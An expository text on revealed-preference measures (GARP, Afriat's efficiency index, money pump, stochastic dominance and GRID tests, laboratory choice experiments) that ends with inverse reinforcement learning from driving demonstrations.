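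Real purchase records often fail GARP, and the test alone does not distinguish a shopper who misread one price tag from one who chooses at random. Economists use several measures of how badly a record fails.

Afriat proposed the most common measure, usually called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), in 1973. For a fraction e, x_t counts as revealed preferred to x_s only if p_t · x_s ≤ e p_t · x_t, and as strictly revealed preferred only if the inequality is strict. This shrinks every budget by the same proportion, so fewer comparisons remain. The index is the largest e at which the purchases pass GARP or, if there is no largest, the upper limit of the values at which they pass. In the first example, both comparisons stay strict until the $9 budgets shrink to $6. At that point each basket costs exactly as much as the other's shrunken budget, so the two can tie and the purchases pass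 GARP. The index is therefore 6/9, or 2/3.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index in terms of overspending. In this example, the shopper could have bought either basket for $6 on the day they paid $9 for the other. So whichever basket an increasing reward ranks higher, it implies that the shopper overspent by at least a third of what they paid on at least one day. For the reward built in the previous example, they overspent by exactly a third on both days. In general, an index of 0.9 means that under every well-behaved reward the shopper could have saved at least 10% on some purchase, and that under some such reward they could have saved essentially no more than 10% on any purchase. Polisson and Quah argue that this interpretation suits grocery data, because shoppers can spend the money they save on things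 the analyst does not observe.

The efficiency index is easy to compute. One can test GARP at e = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^2.376 log n, where n is the number of purchases.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that a departure from optimal choice should be judged by its economic size rather than its statistical significance. In his version of the index, he gives each purchase its own fraction e_t and finds the fractions closest to 1 at which the record passes, for example by minimizing the sum of (1 − e_t)². In the fruit example, the record passes if one fraction is just below 2/3 and the other is 1. This corresponds to one large mistake and one perfect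 purchase, though we can't tell from the data which was which.

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed finding the largest set of purchases that passes GARP, which is equivalent to dropping as few purchases as possible. In this example, one of the two purchases must be dropped. The measure ignores how much money was at stake, so a conflict over one cent counts as much as a conflict over $3. But it doesn't require prices and works for any kind of menu.

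Cherchye and colleagues prove that both of these measures are NP-hard, so no known method computes them quickly on every large data set. They start from the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network in which no two are linked, which is known to be hard. They turn each person into a purchase and set prices so that two purchases conflict exactly when the two people are linked. Finding the largest set of compatible purchases then solves the network problem. For the Houtman–Maks measure, no fast method can even guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true one unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Integer-programming software still handles typical laboratory data sets within seconds.

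### The money pump

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, ask how much money a trader could extract from a shopper who fails GARP. On the first day the trader sells the shopper (4, 1) for $9 and buys (1, 4) for $6. On the second day the trader sells (1, 4) for $9 and buys (4, 1) for $6. The trader's stock is back where it began, and $6 of the shopper's $18 is profit. The money pump index for this cycle is therefore 1/3. In general, for a cycle of k purchases that violates GARP,

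$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \cdot (x_i - x_{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \cdot x_i}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_1.$$

A shopper with many purchases may have many such cycles, each with its own index. Echenique and colleagues summarize these indices by their mean or median, but a record of 26 purchases has about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles. A 2013 comment by Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, shows that computing either the mean or the median is computationally hard. The largest and smallest indices are much easier to compute.

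Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of checkout records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. Of 494 households, 396 violated GARP. Most violations were small, with indices centred around 6% of food spending, or about $12.80 in an average month. Shelf prices often differ from the prices people pay, so the researchers tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of this size, and could not reject that explanation. This is limited evidence that the shoppers were rational, because the test assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household at each purchase, and it uses an upper bound on the effect of errors that makes it reject too rarely.

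A newer measure, from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026), is the most the trader could save by rearranging all the purchases. It can be positive even when the purchases satisfy GARP. For example, a shopper might buy one unit of each of two goods when each costs $1, and two units of each when each costs $2. These purchases satisfy GARP, but swapping the baskets between the two days would cut the total from $10 to $8. Polisson and Quah had used the same purchases to argue that a shopper can reasonably buy more when prices are high, for example to eat better during a festival. Whether the $2 counts against the shopper depends on whether the analyst thinks the timing was a choice.

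### An index of 1 without GARP

The efficiency index can equal 1 even when purchases fail GARP. For example, suppose the shopper's first purchase is still (4, 1) for $9 at prices (2, 1), but on the second day the shopper buys 1 apple and 7 pears for $15 at prices (1, 2). On the first day (1, 7) would also have cost $9, so (4, 1) is at least as good. On the second day (4, 1) would have cost only $6, so (1, 7) is strictly better. These comparisons violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, removes the first comparison and so resolves the conflict.

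| Measure | (4, 1), then (1, 4) | (4, 1), then (1, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 2/3 | 1 |
| Varian's fractions | just under 2/3 for one purchase, 1 for the other | just under 1 for the first purchase, 1 for the second |
| Houtman–Maks: purchases to drop | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | 1/3 | 3/8 |

The second shopper is worse by the money pump index. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which the efficiency index is 1 and the money pump index is as close to 100% as one likes. The efficiency index measures only what it takes to break each cycle at its weakest link, while the money pump index adds up all the links.

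*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes training language models on such measures, shows how an experimenter can avoid the problem. Exact ties have probability zero if the prices come from independent continuous distributions, each choice depends only on its own prices and income, and the chooser always spends the whole budget. The efficiency index then equals 1 only when GARP holds. The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, whatever the prices, but a small change in a purchase can make it jump. If the second shopper had bought slightly more than 7 pears, that basket would have been unaffordable on the first day, GARP would have held, and the index would have dropped from 3/8 to 0.

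### Echenique's criticism

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that many applied papers describe an efficiency index of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of their income. Waste implies that the consumer could have reached the same goal for less, but if no reward fits the choices, it is unclear what the goal was. If the goal is just to own the same baskets, the share of income wasted need not match the index. In Echenique's example, a consumer makes two $1 purchases and has an index of 0.8, but buying each basket at the other's prices would have cost $1.30 in total, a saving of 35%. He accepts the overspending interpretation, which he knew from an earlier draft by Polisson and Quah, and recommends that applied papers adopt their wording.

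He also doubts that the index ranks people correctly. Alice and Bob each make ten purchases, at prices that alternate between two settings. Both have two sets of tastes, the first putting 90% of spending on the second good and the other putting 90% on the first good. Alice uses the first set of tastes nine times out of ten, while Bob switches every time. Both have an index of 0.8, because one conflicting pair is enough to produce it. The Houtman–Maks measure distinguishes them, because removing one purchase makes Alice consistent, while five must be removed for Bob.

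There is also no agreed threshold for a good score. Varian once suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons". Echenique advises reporting several measures together, which seems right because they treat the same purchases so differently. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, but they defend it as a bound on overspending, which does not show whether Alice is more rational than Bob.

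### When a pass means little

Whether a shopper passes GARP also depends on the budgets. If the budget lines never cross, which is often the case when incomes change much more than relative prices, every shopper who spends the whole budget passes. Suppose the fruit shopper has $9 at the first prices and $20 at the second. Every basket affordable on the first day then costs less than $20 on the second. A shopper who spends the full $20 on the second day must therefore buy a basket that was unaffordable on the first, so the two purchases cannot conflict.

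In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this by simulating shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many fail. The share that fails is the test's power against random choice. For the two $9 budgets, suppose a shopper picks each basket uniformly at random from its budget line. The lines cross at (3, 3), and a third of each line lies inside the other budget. GARP fails only if both baskets land in those parts, which happens one time in nine. A random shopper therefore passes 89% of the time, so a pass by a real shopper is very weak evidence of a stable reward. With five random purchases at each pair of prices, about 75% of random shoppers fail, so a pass is much stronger evidence.

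The efficiency index needs the same comparison, because a score of 0.95 is unimpressive if random shoppers typically get 0.95 on the same budgets. But Echenique shows that random choice can be a poor guide to whether a test will detect a particular kind of inconsistency. He imagines a shopper who spends 98% of a $1 budget on good 2 in the first period and 98% on good 3 in the second. In one experiment, good 3 is cheap in the first period and good 2 is cheap in the second, and the shopper's index is about 0.2. In another, good 1 is cheap in the second period instead of good 2, and the shopper passes. Random shoppers fail equally often in both experiments, because the prices differ only in how the goods are labelled.

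## People choosing between gambles: better odds of more money

Suppose the shopper buys tickets on a fair coin flip instead of apples and pears. A heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails. The basket (1, 4), with one heads ticket and four tails tickets, is a gamble that pays $1 or $4 with equal chances. Economists call the possible outcomes "states" and these tickets "Arrow securities."

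If the analyst assumes only that more of every good is better, one gamble dominates another when it pays at least as much in both states and more in at least one. First-order stochastic dominance ranks more pairs of gambles, because it depends only on the chances of exceeding each amount of money, regardless of the state in which the gamble pays it.

When the states are equally likely, we can check for stochastic dominance by sorting each gamble's payoffs from lowest to highest and comparing them in that order. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, compare (1, 3) with (2, 1). Sorted, the first pays 1 and 3 and the second pays 1 and 2, so (1, 3) strictly dominates (2, 1) even though it pays less on heads. A gamble that pays more in every state also dominates stochastically. Stochastic dominance therefore keeps all the comparisons from state-by-state dominance and adds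 others, so fewer orderings respect it.

Even a single purchase can now be inconsistent. Suppose heads tickets cost $1 and tails tickets cost $2, and someone spends $9 on (1, 4). This passes GARP because there is no other purchase for it to conflict with. But the same $9 could have bought (7, 1), which pays $7 or $1 with equal chances, while (1, 4) pays $4 or $1 with equal chances.

Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, works out when this can happen with two states. Another gamble on the same budget line strictly dominates the chosen one exactly when both of these hold:

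- one state is at least as likely as the other and its ticket costs no more, with at least one of these comparisons strict;
- the buyer takes fewer of that state's tickets than of the other's.

The proof swaps the two payoffs. In Williams's example, the states are equally likely, the tickets cost $0.40 and $0.60, and the buyer spends $12 on the gamble (7.5, 15). The swapped gamble (15, 7.5) has the same chances of the same amounts but costs only $10.50, so the buyer could have spent the other $1.50 on more tickets. If the more likely state has the more expensive ticket, no gamble on the budget line dominates any other, so a single choice from that budget cannot fail the test.

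### Adding the mirror images

With two equally likely states, a continuous reward respects stochastic dominance exactly when it increases in each payoff and stays the same when the two payoffs are swapped. The analyst can therefore test whether purchases are consistent with such a reward by adding, for every real purchase, an imaginary one with both the prices and the payoffs swapped, and then running GARP on the doubled data.

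The mirror image of buying (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) is buying (4, 1) at prices (2, 1). The fruit shopper made these two purchases in the previous section, and they failed GARP with an efficiency index of 2/3. Here the index is the $6 cost of an equivalent gamble, (4, 1), divided by the $9 the buyer paid for (1, 4).

If a symmetric, increasing reward explains the real purchases, it also explains the mirrored ones, so the doubled data pass. Conversely, if the doubled data pass, Afriat's theorem gives an increasing reward U that explains them all. Assign each gamble x the value U(x) + U(x′), where x′ is its mirror image. This new reward is increasing and symmetric. It also explains the real purchases, because each chosen gamble has the highest U among the gambles the buyer could afford, and its mirror image has the highest U among the mirror images of those gambles, so the chosen gamble has the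 highest sum.

With three equally likely states, each purchase has six versions, one for each order of the states, so 50 purchases become 300.

The trick fails when the odds are unequal, because swapping the payoffs then changes the gamble. If tails has a 2/3 chance, for example, (1, 4) is strictly better than (4, 1). The analyst can instead use the general procedure of Nishimura and colleagues, with first-order stochastic dominance as the dominance relation. This version of the test is called F-GARP, where the F stands for "first-order".

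### Expected utility and the GRID method

Most theories of choice under risk assume more than dominance. In expected utility theory, the reward of a gamble is the average of u(payoff) over the states, weighted by their probabilities, where u is an increasing function of money. The theory depends on the independence axiom, under which if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Since Maurice Allais criticized the axiom in 1953, theorists have proposed many alternatives that drop it but keep dominance. In one, rank-dependent utility, the weight on a state depends on whether it pays more or less than the others. When there are two states, disappointment aversion is a special case of rank-dependent utility, and the two theories are equivalent if the states are equally likely.

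These theories are harder to test on purchases than on choices between two gambles, because a buyer chooses one gamble over infinitely many others. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) showed that checking finitely many of them is enough. The authors named the method GRID, for Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains, in the published version, *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (2020).

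The analyst lists every payoff the buyer chose in any state, adds zero, and forms a grid of all gambles with payoffs from this list. Each chosen gamble must be at least as good as every affordable gamble on the grid, and strictly better than those that cost less than the budget. For expected utility, each requirement is a linear inequality in the unknown values of u, so a linear program can check whether all the inequalities can hold together. With 50 purchases and two states, the list has at most 101 amounts and the grid at most 10,201 gambles.

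The grid is enough because rounding each payoff of an affordable gamble down to the nearest amount on the list gives a gamble that is on the grid and still affordable. The chosen gamble is at least as good as this rounded one. If u gives every amount the value of its rounded-down version, the original and rounded gambles are equally good, so the chosen gamble is at least as good as everything in the budget. This u is a step function, and the rest of the proof replaces it with one that is continuous and strictly increasing.

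Polisson and colleagues construct three purchases that respect dominance but contradict expected utility. In one version, with equally likely states, the buyer takes

- (4, 4) for $12 at prices (1, 2), when (6, 3) costs the same;
- (6, 6) for $18 at prices (2, 1), when (4, 10) costs the same;
- (3, 10) for $19 at prices (3, 1), when (4, 6) costs $18.

The first purchase requires 2u(4) ≥ u(6) + u(3), and the second requires 2u(6) ≥ u(4) + u(10). Adding these and cancelling gives u(4) + u(6) ≥ u(3) + u(10). But the third purchase requires u(3) + u(10) > u(4) + u(6), which contradicts this. Rank-dependent utility can explain all three purchases if the worse payoff has a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

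Unlike many earlier tests, GRID does not assume that the buyer dislikes risk (that is, that u is concave). It also works on any closed and bounded budget. This matters for the efficiency index, which compares the chosen gamble with a shrunken budget that no longer contains it, and the two together don't form an ordinary budget.

### Fifty purchases each

In 2007 Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv published an experiment in which 93 undergraduates at Berkeley each divided a budget between two tickets 50 times. The students saw a budget line on a screen and clicked on a point, with prices that varied at random. The states were equally likely for 47 students and had chances of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46. The 2017 working paper reports how many of them pass each test, both exactly and with an efficiency index of at least 0.95 or 0.9:

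| Test | Equal odds (of 47): exact | 0.95 | 0.9 | Unequal odds (of 46): exact | 0.95 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 12 | 32 | 38 | 4 | 29 | 37 |
| Stochastic dominance (F-GARP) | 1 | 23 | 30 | 3 | 26 | 33 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 1 | 23 | 30 | 2 | 24 | 33 |
| Disappointment aversion | 1 | 23 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 18 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 18 |

Once the test includes dominance, almost nobody passes it exactly. At the 0.9 level, dominance excludes 8 of the 38 students who pass GARP with equal odds, but only 4 of the 37 who pass with unequal odds. This difference is expected, because dominance makes a gamble and its mirror image equally good when the odds are equal, but only makes one better than the other when the odds are unequal. Requiring rank-dependent utility excludes nobody else at this level. Requiring expected utility also excludes nobody else with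 equal odds, but it excludes 15 of the remaining 33 students with unequal odds.

Rank-dependent utility can explain the choices of those 15 students without large distortions of the odds. It still explains all 15 when the weight on the worse state is limited to between 0.25 and 0.45 if that state's true chance is 1/3, and to between 0.55 and 0.75 if its true chance is 2/3.

Fewer people pass the test of a stricter theory, but passing is more informative. To account for both, Polisson and colleagues use Reinhard Selten's index of predictive success, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of randomly generated data sets that pass. With 50 purchases, random choices almost never pass any of the five tests at 0.9, so every test has a power of about 1 and its predictive success is roughly its pass rate. Plain GARP scores highest, at about 80% in both groups.

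They therefore repeat the comparison using only the students and random data sets that pass GARP at 0.9. With equal odds, all four stricter tests still have a power of about 1 and a predictive success of 0.79. With unequal odds, dominance has a power of 0.88 and the other three about 1. Predictive success is then 0.77 for dominance, 0.89 for rank-dependent utility, 0.54 for disappointment aversion and 0.49 for expected utility. Rank-dependent utility has higher predictive success than dominance because the same 33 students pass both tests, but fewer random data sets pass the test for rank-dependent utility.

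### Nested tests

Each test in the table keeps the previous test's assumptions and adds to them. To find out which assumption a person violates, an analyst can run the test without it and then with it, and attribute any drop in the score to that assumption. The scores must be on the same scale, which is one reason for using the efficiency index throughout.

Dembo and colleagues designed an experiment for this purpose. They recruited 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA, each of whom made 50 purchases with three equally likely states and three tickets. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the student according to it. The researchers calculated three efficiency indices for each student:

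| What the reward must satisfy | Median index | Share of students above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| More in every state is better | 0.968 | 63.1% |
| Also respects stochastic dominance | 0.898 | 28.0% |
| Also has the expected utility form | 0.874 | 16.1% |

The median score is 0.032 below perfect when the test requires only an ordering that increases in every payoff. Adding stochastic dominance lowers the median by another 0.070, and adding expected utility lowers it by another 0.024. These differences between medians are not a typical student's losses, but the individual scores show a similar pattern. For 143 of the 168 students, the shortfall from a perfect score under stochastic dominance (1 minus the second index) is larger than the further drop from adding expected utility. For 65 students, adding expected utility does not lower the score.

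This is a problem for the alternatives to expected utility, which drop independence to fit the data better but keep the assumptions that caused a larger misfit for most of these students. Dembo and colleagues also looked at 956 people who made two-state choices with equal odds. For 850 of them, the shortfall from dominance was significantly larger than the further drop. The result was less clear for the 46 Berkeley students with unequal odds, whose departures from independence were about as large as the others.

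With three states, a person with circular preferences could fail GARP without any two purchases directly conflicting, so the choices also test transitivity. Every student who failed GARP had two purchases that directly conflicted, so allowing circular preferences would not have explained any more students' choices.

The efficiency index can hide violations of independence. If a student's budgets have to shrink by 15% to remove the dominance conflicts, this also removes any independence conflicts that need a smaller reduction. The 65 students with no further drop may therefore have violated independence too. To test how much this matters, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who choose at random but have the same dominance scores as real students. If shrinking the budgets were hiding the violations, the simulated people should show equally small further drops, but their drops were larger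 on average at every level of the dominance score. Among those who scored above 0.95 on dominance, the shortfall from dominance was larger than the further drop for 65.5% of the real students and 4.2% of the simulated ones. Between 0.80 and 0.85 it was larger for nearly everyone in both groups, so the comparison is not very informative in that range.

Nested tests also need enough power at each step. Among simulated people who respect dominance perfectly but otherwise choose at random, more than 80% score above 0.9 on expected utility when there are two states, and just over 20% when there are three. A high score in a two-state experiment is therefore weak evidence for expected utility. The 2017 working paper reports more power. With equal odds, 87% of the random data sets that pass dominance at 0.9 fail expected utility at 0.9. This is probably because those data sets only had to pass dominance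 at 0.9, and most of the error allowed at that threshold was already needed to pass.

### Taste, inattention or the mouse

A person could buy a dominated gamble because they want it. Someone who feels lucky about heads might consistently prefer a dollar on heads to a dollar on tails. This person would pass GARP but fail the test with mirror images. Of the 12 Berkeley students who passed GARP exactly with equal odds, 11 failed the exact test that includes dominance. But small slips would produce the same result. A cautious student who aims for equal payoffs but clicks slightly to the wrong side of the diagonal also buys a dominated gamble.

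Strong loss aversion can also make people prefer a dominated gamble, because they mind the disappointment of the lower payoff more than they enjoy the higher one. But Dembo and colleagues show that when states are equally likely, any purchases from budgets that loss-averse preferences explain can also be explained by a reward that respects dominance. This is because people with these preferences still don't care which state gives which payoff, and there is always a slightly different gamble they would prefer.

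Williams's data show how much depends on the task. They come from an experiment by Friedman and colleagues (2022) in which 142 students at UC Santa Cruz made 56 choices in six kinds of task. The analysis covers 140 of the students. Dominated choices were possible in five of the six kinds, which included budget lines, "jars" (students used sliders to spend cash on two tickets), and price lists. A price list has six rows, each with a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble. Someone who switches back and forth going down the list ends up with a dominated combination. One version of the price list showed each row as two dots on a budget line.

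| Task | Chances to violate dominance | Violations | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 263 (13%) | 761 (39%) |
| Jars, unspent cash kept | 1,278 | 131 (10%) | 497 (39%) |
| Jars, unspent cash not kept | 1,247 | 135 (11%) | 484 (39%) |
| Price list | 280 | 23 (8%) | 253 (90%) |
| Price list as dots (first price) | 70 | 8 (11%) | 63 (90%) |
| Price list as dots (second price) | 70 | 13 (19%) | 63 (90%) |

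The same students made somewhat more dominated choices when clicking on a line than when moving sliders, and nearly twice as many students made at least one such choice when clicking. A taste for dominated gambles should not depend on the controls, so this suggests that the interface contributes to these choices.

The size of the violations also suggests this. Williams measures size by the product of two logarithms, which for equal odds are the log of the ratio between the two prices and the log of the ratio between the two payoffs. A violation counts as major if the product is at least 1. Only 39 of the 4,485 budget-line and jar choices were major violations, and 77% of the students made none. But this cutoff is generous, since buying (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) scores 0.96 and so counts as minor, although it wastes a third of the money. It is more convincing that more than half of the budget-line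 violations score below 0.05, which at prices (1, 2) means buying less than about 7.5% more of the expensive ticket than of the cheap one. Williams thinks these students probably meant to click on equal payoffs and missed by a few pixels.

Missed clicks probably don't explain the low scores in the other experiments, though. At prices (1, 2), a buyer with $9 who aims at (3, 3) would have to land on about (2.4, 3.3) to lose 10%. If the budget line meets the cheaper axis at 100 tokens, this is a miss of nearly 7 tokens along that axis. Yet 8 of the 47 Berkeley students with equal odds passed GARP at 0.9 and failed dominance at the same level.

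Inattention could explain larger mistakes, but only if it were persistent. If students usually chose sensibly but occasionally clicked at random, they would often score much better on half of their purchases than on all 50, because many halves would miss the worst lapses. Dembo and colleagues found that the average dominance index was only slightly higher on random halves than on the full data (0.908 against 0.875), and that the two had a correlation of 0.97 across students. They take this as evidence against occasional lapses. They also cite an experiment by Breig and Feldman (2024), who gave people random opportunities to revise their decisions without pointing out any violations. Several measures of decision quality improved, which suggests that people were not satisfied with their first choices.

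These errors are more than laboratory noise. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014) gave a nationally representative sample of Dutch adults 25 budgets, each with two equally likely states, and found that people who chose more consistently tended to live in wealthier households. This correlation does not show that better choices made them wealthier, but Dembo and colleagues cite it as one reason for keeping mistakes in their data, since they aim to describe how people choose. An analyst who wants to infer what people value has more reason to impose dominance and treat the violations as errors.

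## Learning to drive from demonstrations: features known to be good or bad

A person demonstrating a task can make mistakes, just as a buyer of gambles can, and a program that copies the demonstration also copies the mistakes. If we specify which features of the task are good and which are bad, the program can outperform the person. This information also limits which rewards can explain the demonstration.

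### Features, weights and totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state s by k numbers φ₁(s), …, φ_k(s), called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. A policy's total for feature i is the expected sum of that feature over time, with later moments discounted by γ:

$$\mu_i(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_i(s_t)\Big].$$

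If γ is 0.9 and a feature equals 1 at every step, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy's value is the same weighted sum of its totals, V(π) = w · μ(π). Two policies with equal totals are therefore equally good whatever the weights, so k numbers are enough to describe each policy on the menu.

If every feature is coded so that more of it is better, policies can be compared like baskets of goods. One policy dominates another if its total is at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. The dominant policy's value is then at least as high under all non-negative weights, and strictly higher if all the weights are positive. The signs of the weights alone don't determine any other ranking, because a policy with a lower total on even one feature is worse when all the weight is on that feature.

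Suppose an expert has totals of 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for distance from other cars, and a candidate policy has totals of 0.7 and 0.9. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the candidate's advantage is 0.1w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is always 0.1. We can therefore prefer the candidate without knowing the weights, and no allowed weights make the expert's driving optimal.

### Matching the expert

Abbeel and Ng make no assumption about signs. They only require that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If the distance between a policy's totals and the expert's is at most ε, the two values then differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are. So a program can drive nearly as well as the expert without ever learning the true reward. Their algorithm works as follows:

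1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, some mixture of the policies has totals within ε of the expert's. A mixture means picking one policy at random before the drive and following it throughout, so its totals are averages of the individual policies' totals.

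In a simpler version of step 2, the new weights are the expert's totals minus those of the current mixture. If the program starts from the candidate with totals (0.7, 0.9), the next weights are (−0.1, −0.1), which reward driving slower and closer to other cars. Matching the expert's totals moves the program back to (0.6, 0.8), although the candidate was better on both features.

This makes sense if the expert might have unusual tastes. One of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The program imitated all five. It gave collisions a weight of 0.234 for the nasty driver and −0.077 for a "nice" driver. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, it gave the middle lane a weight of 0.813 and collisions 0.009. These weights are sensible, but the theory guarantees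 only the policy's performance. Without a sign constraint, the method also can't distinguish a driver who wants to crash from one who crashes by accident.

### A game against the least favourable weights

Syed and Schapire allow only non-negative weights that sum to 1, and look for the mixture ψ with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w}\, [\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,].$$

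The least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the feature where the policy gains least. A policy's score is therefore its smallest gain on any feature, which is 0.1 for the candidate above.

Suppose the program can drive fast, with totals (1.0, 0.6), or carefully, with totals (0.4, 1.2). Neither policy dominates the expert, since each gains 0.4 on one feature and loses 0.2 on the other. But a program that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin before the drive has totals of (0.7, 0.9), the same as the candidate, and gains 0.1 on each feature. If these two policies and the expert's are the only ones available, no mixture has a larger minimum gain, so v* is 0.1.

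By von Neumann's minmax theorem, v* is the same if we fix the weights first and then choose the best policy for them. v* is therefore the smallest amount, over all admissible weights, by which the expert falls short of the best policy. It is never negative, because the best policy for any given weights is at least as good as the expert. The expert is optimal under some admissible reward exactly when v* is 0. In the example, equal weights minimise the shortfall, but the expert's driving still scores 0.7 under them, while the alternatives score 0.8. v* resembles Afriat's efficiency index, which also measures the least a chooser could have lost under any admissible reward.

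This also explains why the method goes back to imitation when a designer includes every feature and its negative. Any gain on a feature is then a loss on its negative, so no policy has a positive smallest gain, and v* is 0.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The menu is usually too large to list. With only 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies that fix one action per state. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt a method that Freund and Schapire published in 1999 for games too large to write down:

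1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Compute that policy's totals and subtract the expert's.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the more the policy gained on that feature, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then return the mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability.

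The factor in step 4 is β raised to the power G_i, where

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k / T}}, \qquad G_i = \frac{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i - \hat\mu_{E,i}) + 2}{4},$$

and μ̂_E is the average of the expert's totals over the demonstrations.

In the example, driving fast and driving carefully tie in the first round. If the program picks the fast policy, the weight on speed falls and the careful policy is best in the second round. The careful policy's gain on distance makes the weights equal again, and the two policies keep alternating. After any even number of rounds, the mixture has totals of (0.7, 0.9). The algorithm returns a policy, but averaging the weights over the rounds gives the closest thing here to an inferred reward. This average approximates the weights that minimize the best policy's advantage over the expert.

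With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture satisfies

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon,$$

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{9 \ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for imperfect planning, demonstrations that stop early, and rewards that the features don't fully capture. Demonstrations matter because the expert's totals are only estimates, so an apparent gain of 0.1 could come from an unlucky sample of the expert's driving.

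Suppose there are 3 features, δ is 5%, the allowances are negligible, and ε is a tenth of the largest total a feature can have. The guarantee then requires about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 demonstrations. With 30 features it requires about 12,800 demonstrations, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of features. These are worst-case figures, and Abbeel and Ng got reasonable imitations from a single two-minute drive. Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than the number of features, but Syed and Schapire believe that the better analysis also applies to matching, so they do not claim that their algorithm needs fewer demonstrations. It does need far fewer rounds when there are many features.

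### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a simulator with random traffic on a three-lane highway. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 when the car was off the road and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

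| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game against the fast demonstrator | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game against the bad demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game without a demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

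For the last row, they set the expert's totals to zero, so the program maximized its smallest feature total. Since the result is the same as with the bad demonstrator, the bad demonstrations seem to have added nothing beyond the signs of the features.

The fast demonstrator already drove at maximum speed and never left the road, so no policy could improve on every feature, and v* is 0. A reward based only on speed explains this driver perfectly. The guarantee is only that the learned policy will be about as good as the demonstrator, which a copy of the demonstrator would also satisfy. The program still halved the collisions, probably because its weights are always positive. A policy that is optimal for positive weights cannot have more collisions than another policy that matches it on speed and off-road driving.

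So a v* of 0 does not mean that the demonstrator respected dominance. The program's policy dominates the fast demonstrator's, since it is equal on two features and better on the third. An analyst who is sure that collisions are bad should require a positive weight on them, and then no admissible reward explains this driver's behavior. The experiment shows that the method can use such knowledge when the demonstrators' faults are extreme, but not how much the method would improve on ordinary human driving.

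### From driving to radars

When all the demonstrations come from one environment, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum rules out very little. If the expert's totals are the best available under some reward that increases in every total, then no policy gains on every feature, so v* is 0 and some non-negative weights also explain the expert's driving. With several environments, the assumption matters more because the same weights must explain the driving in all of them.

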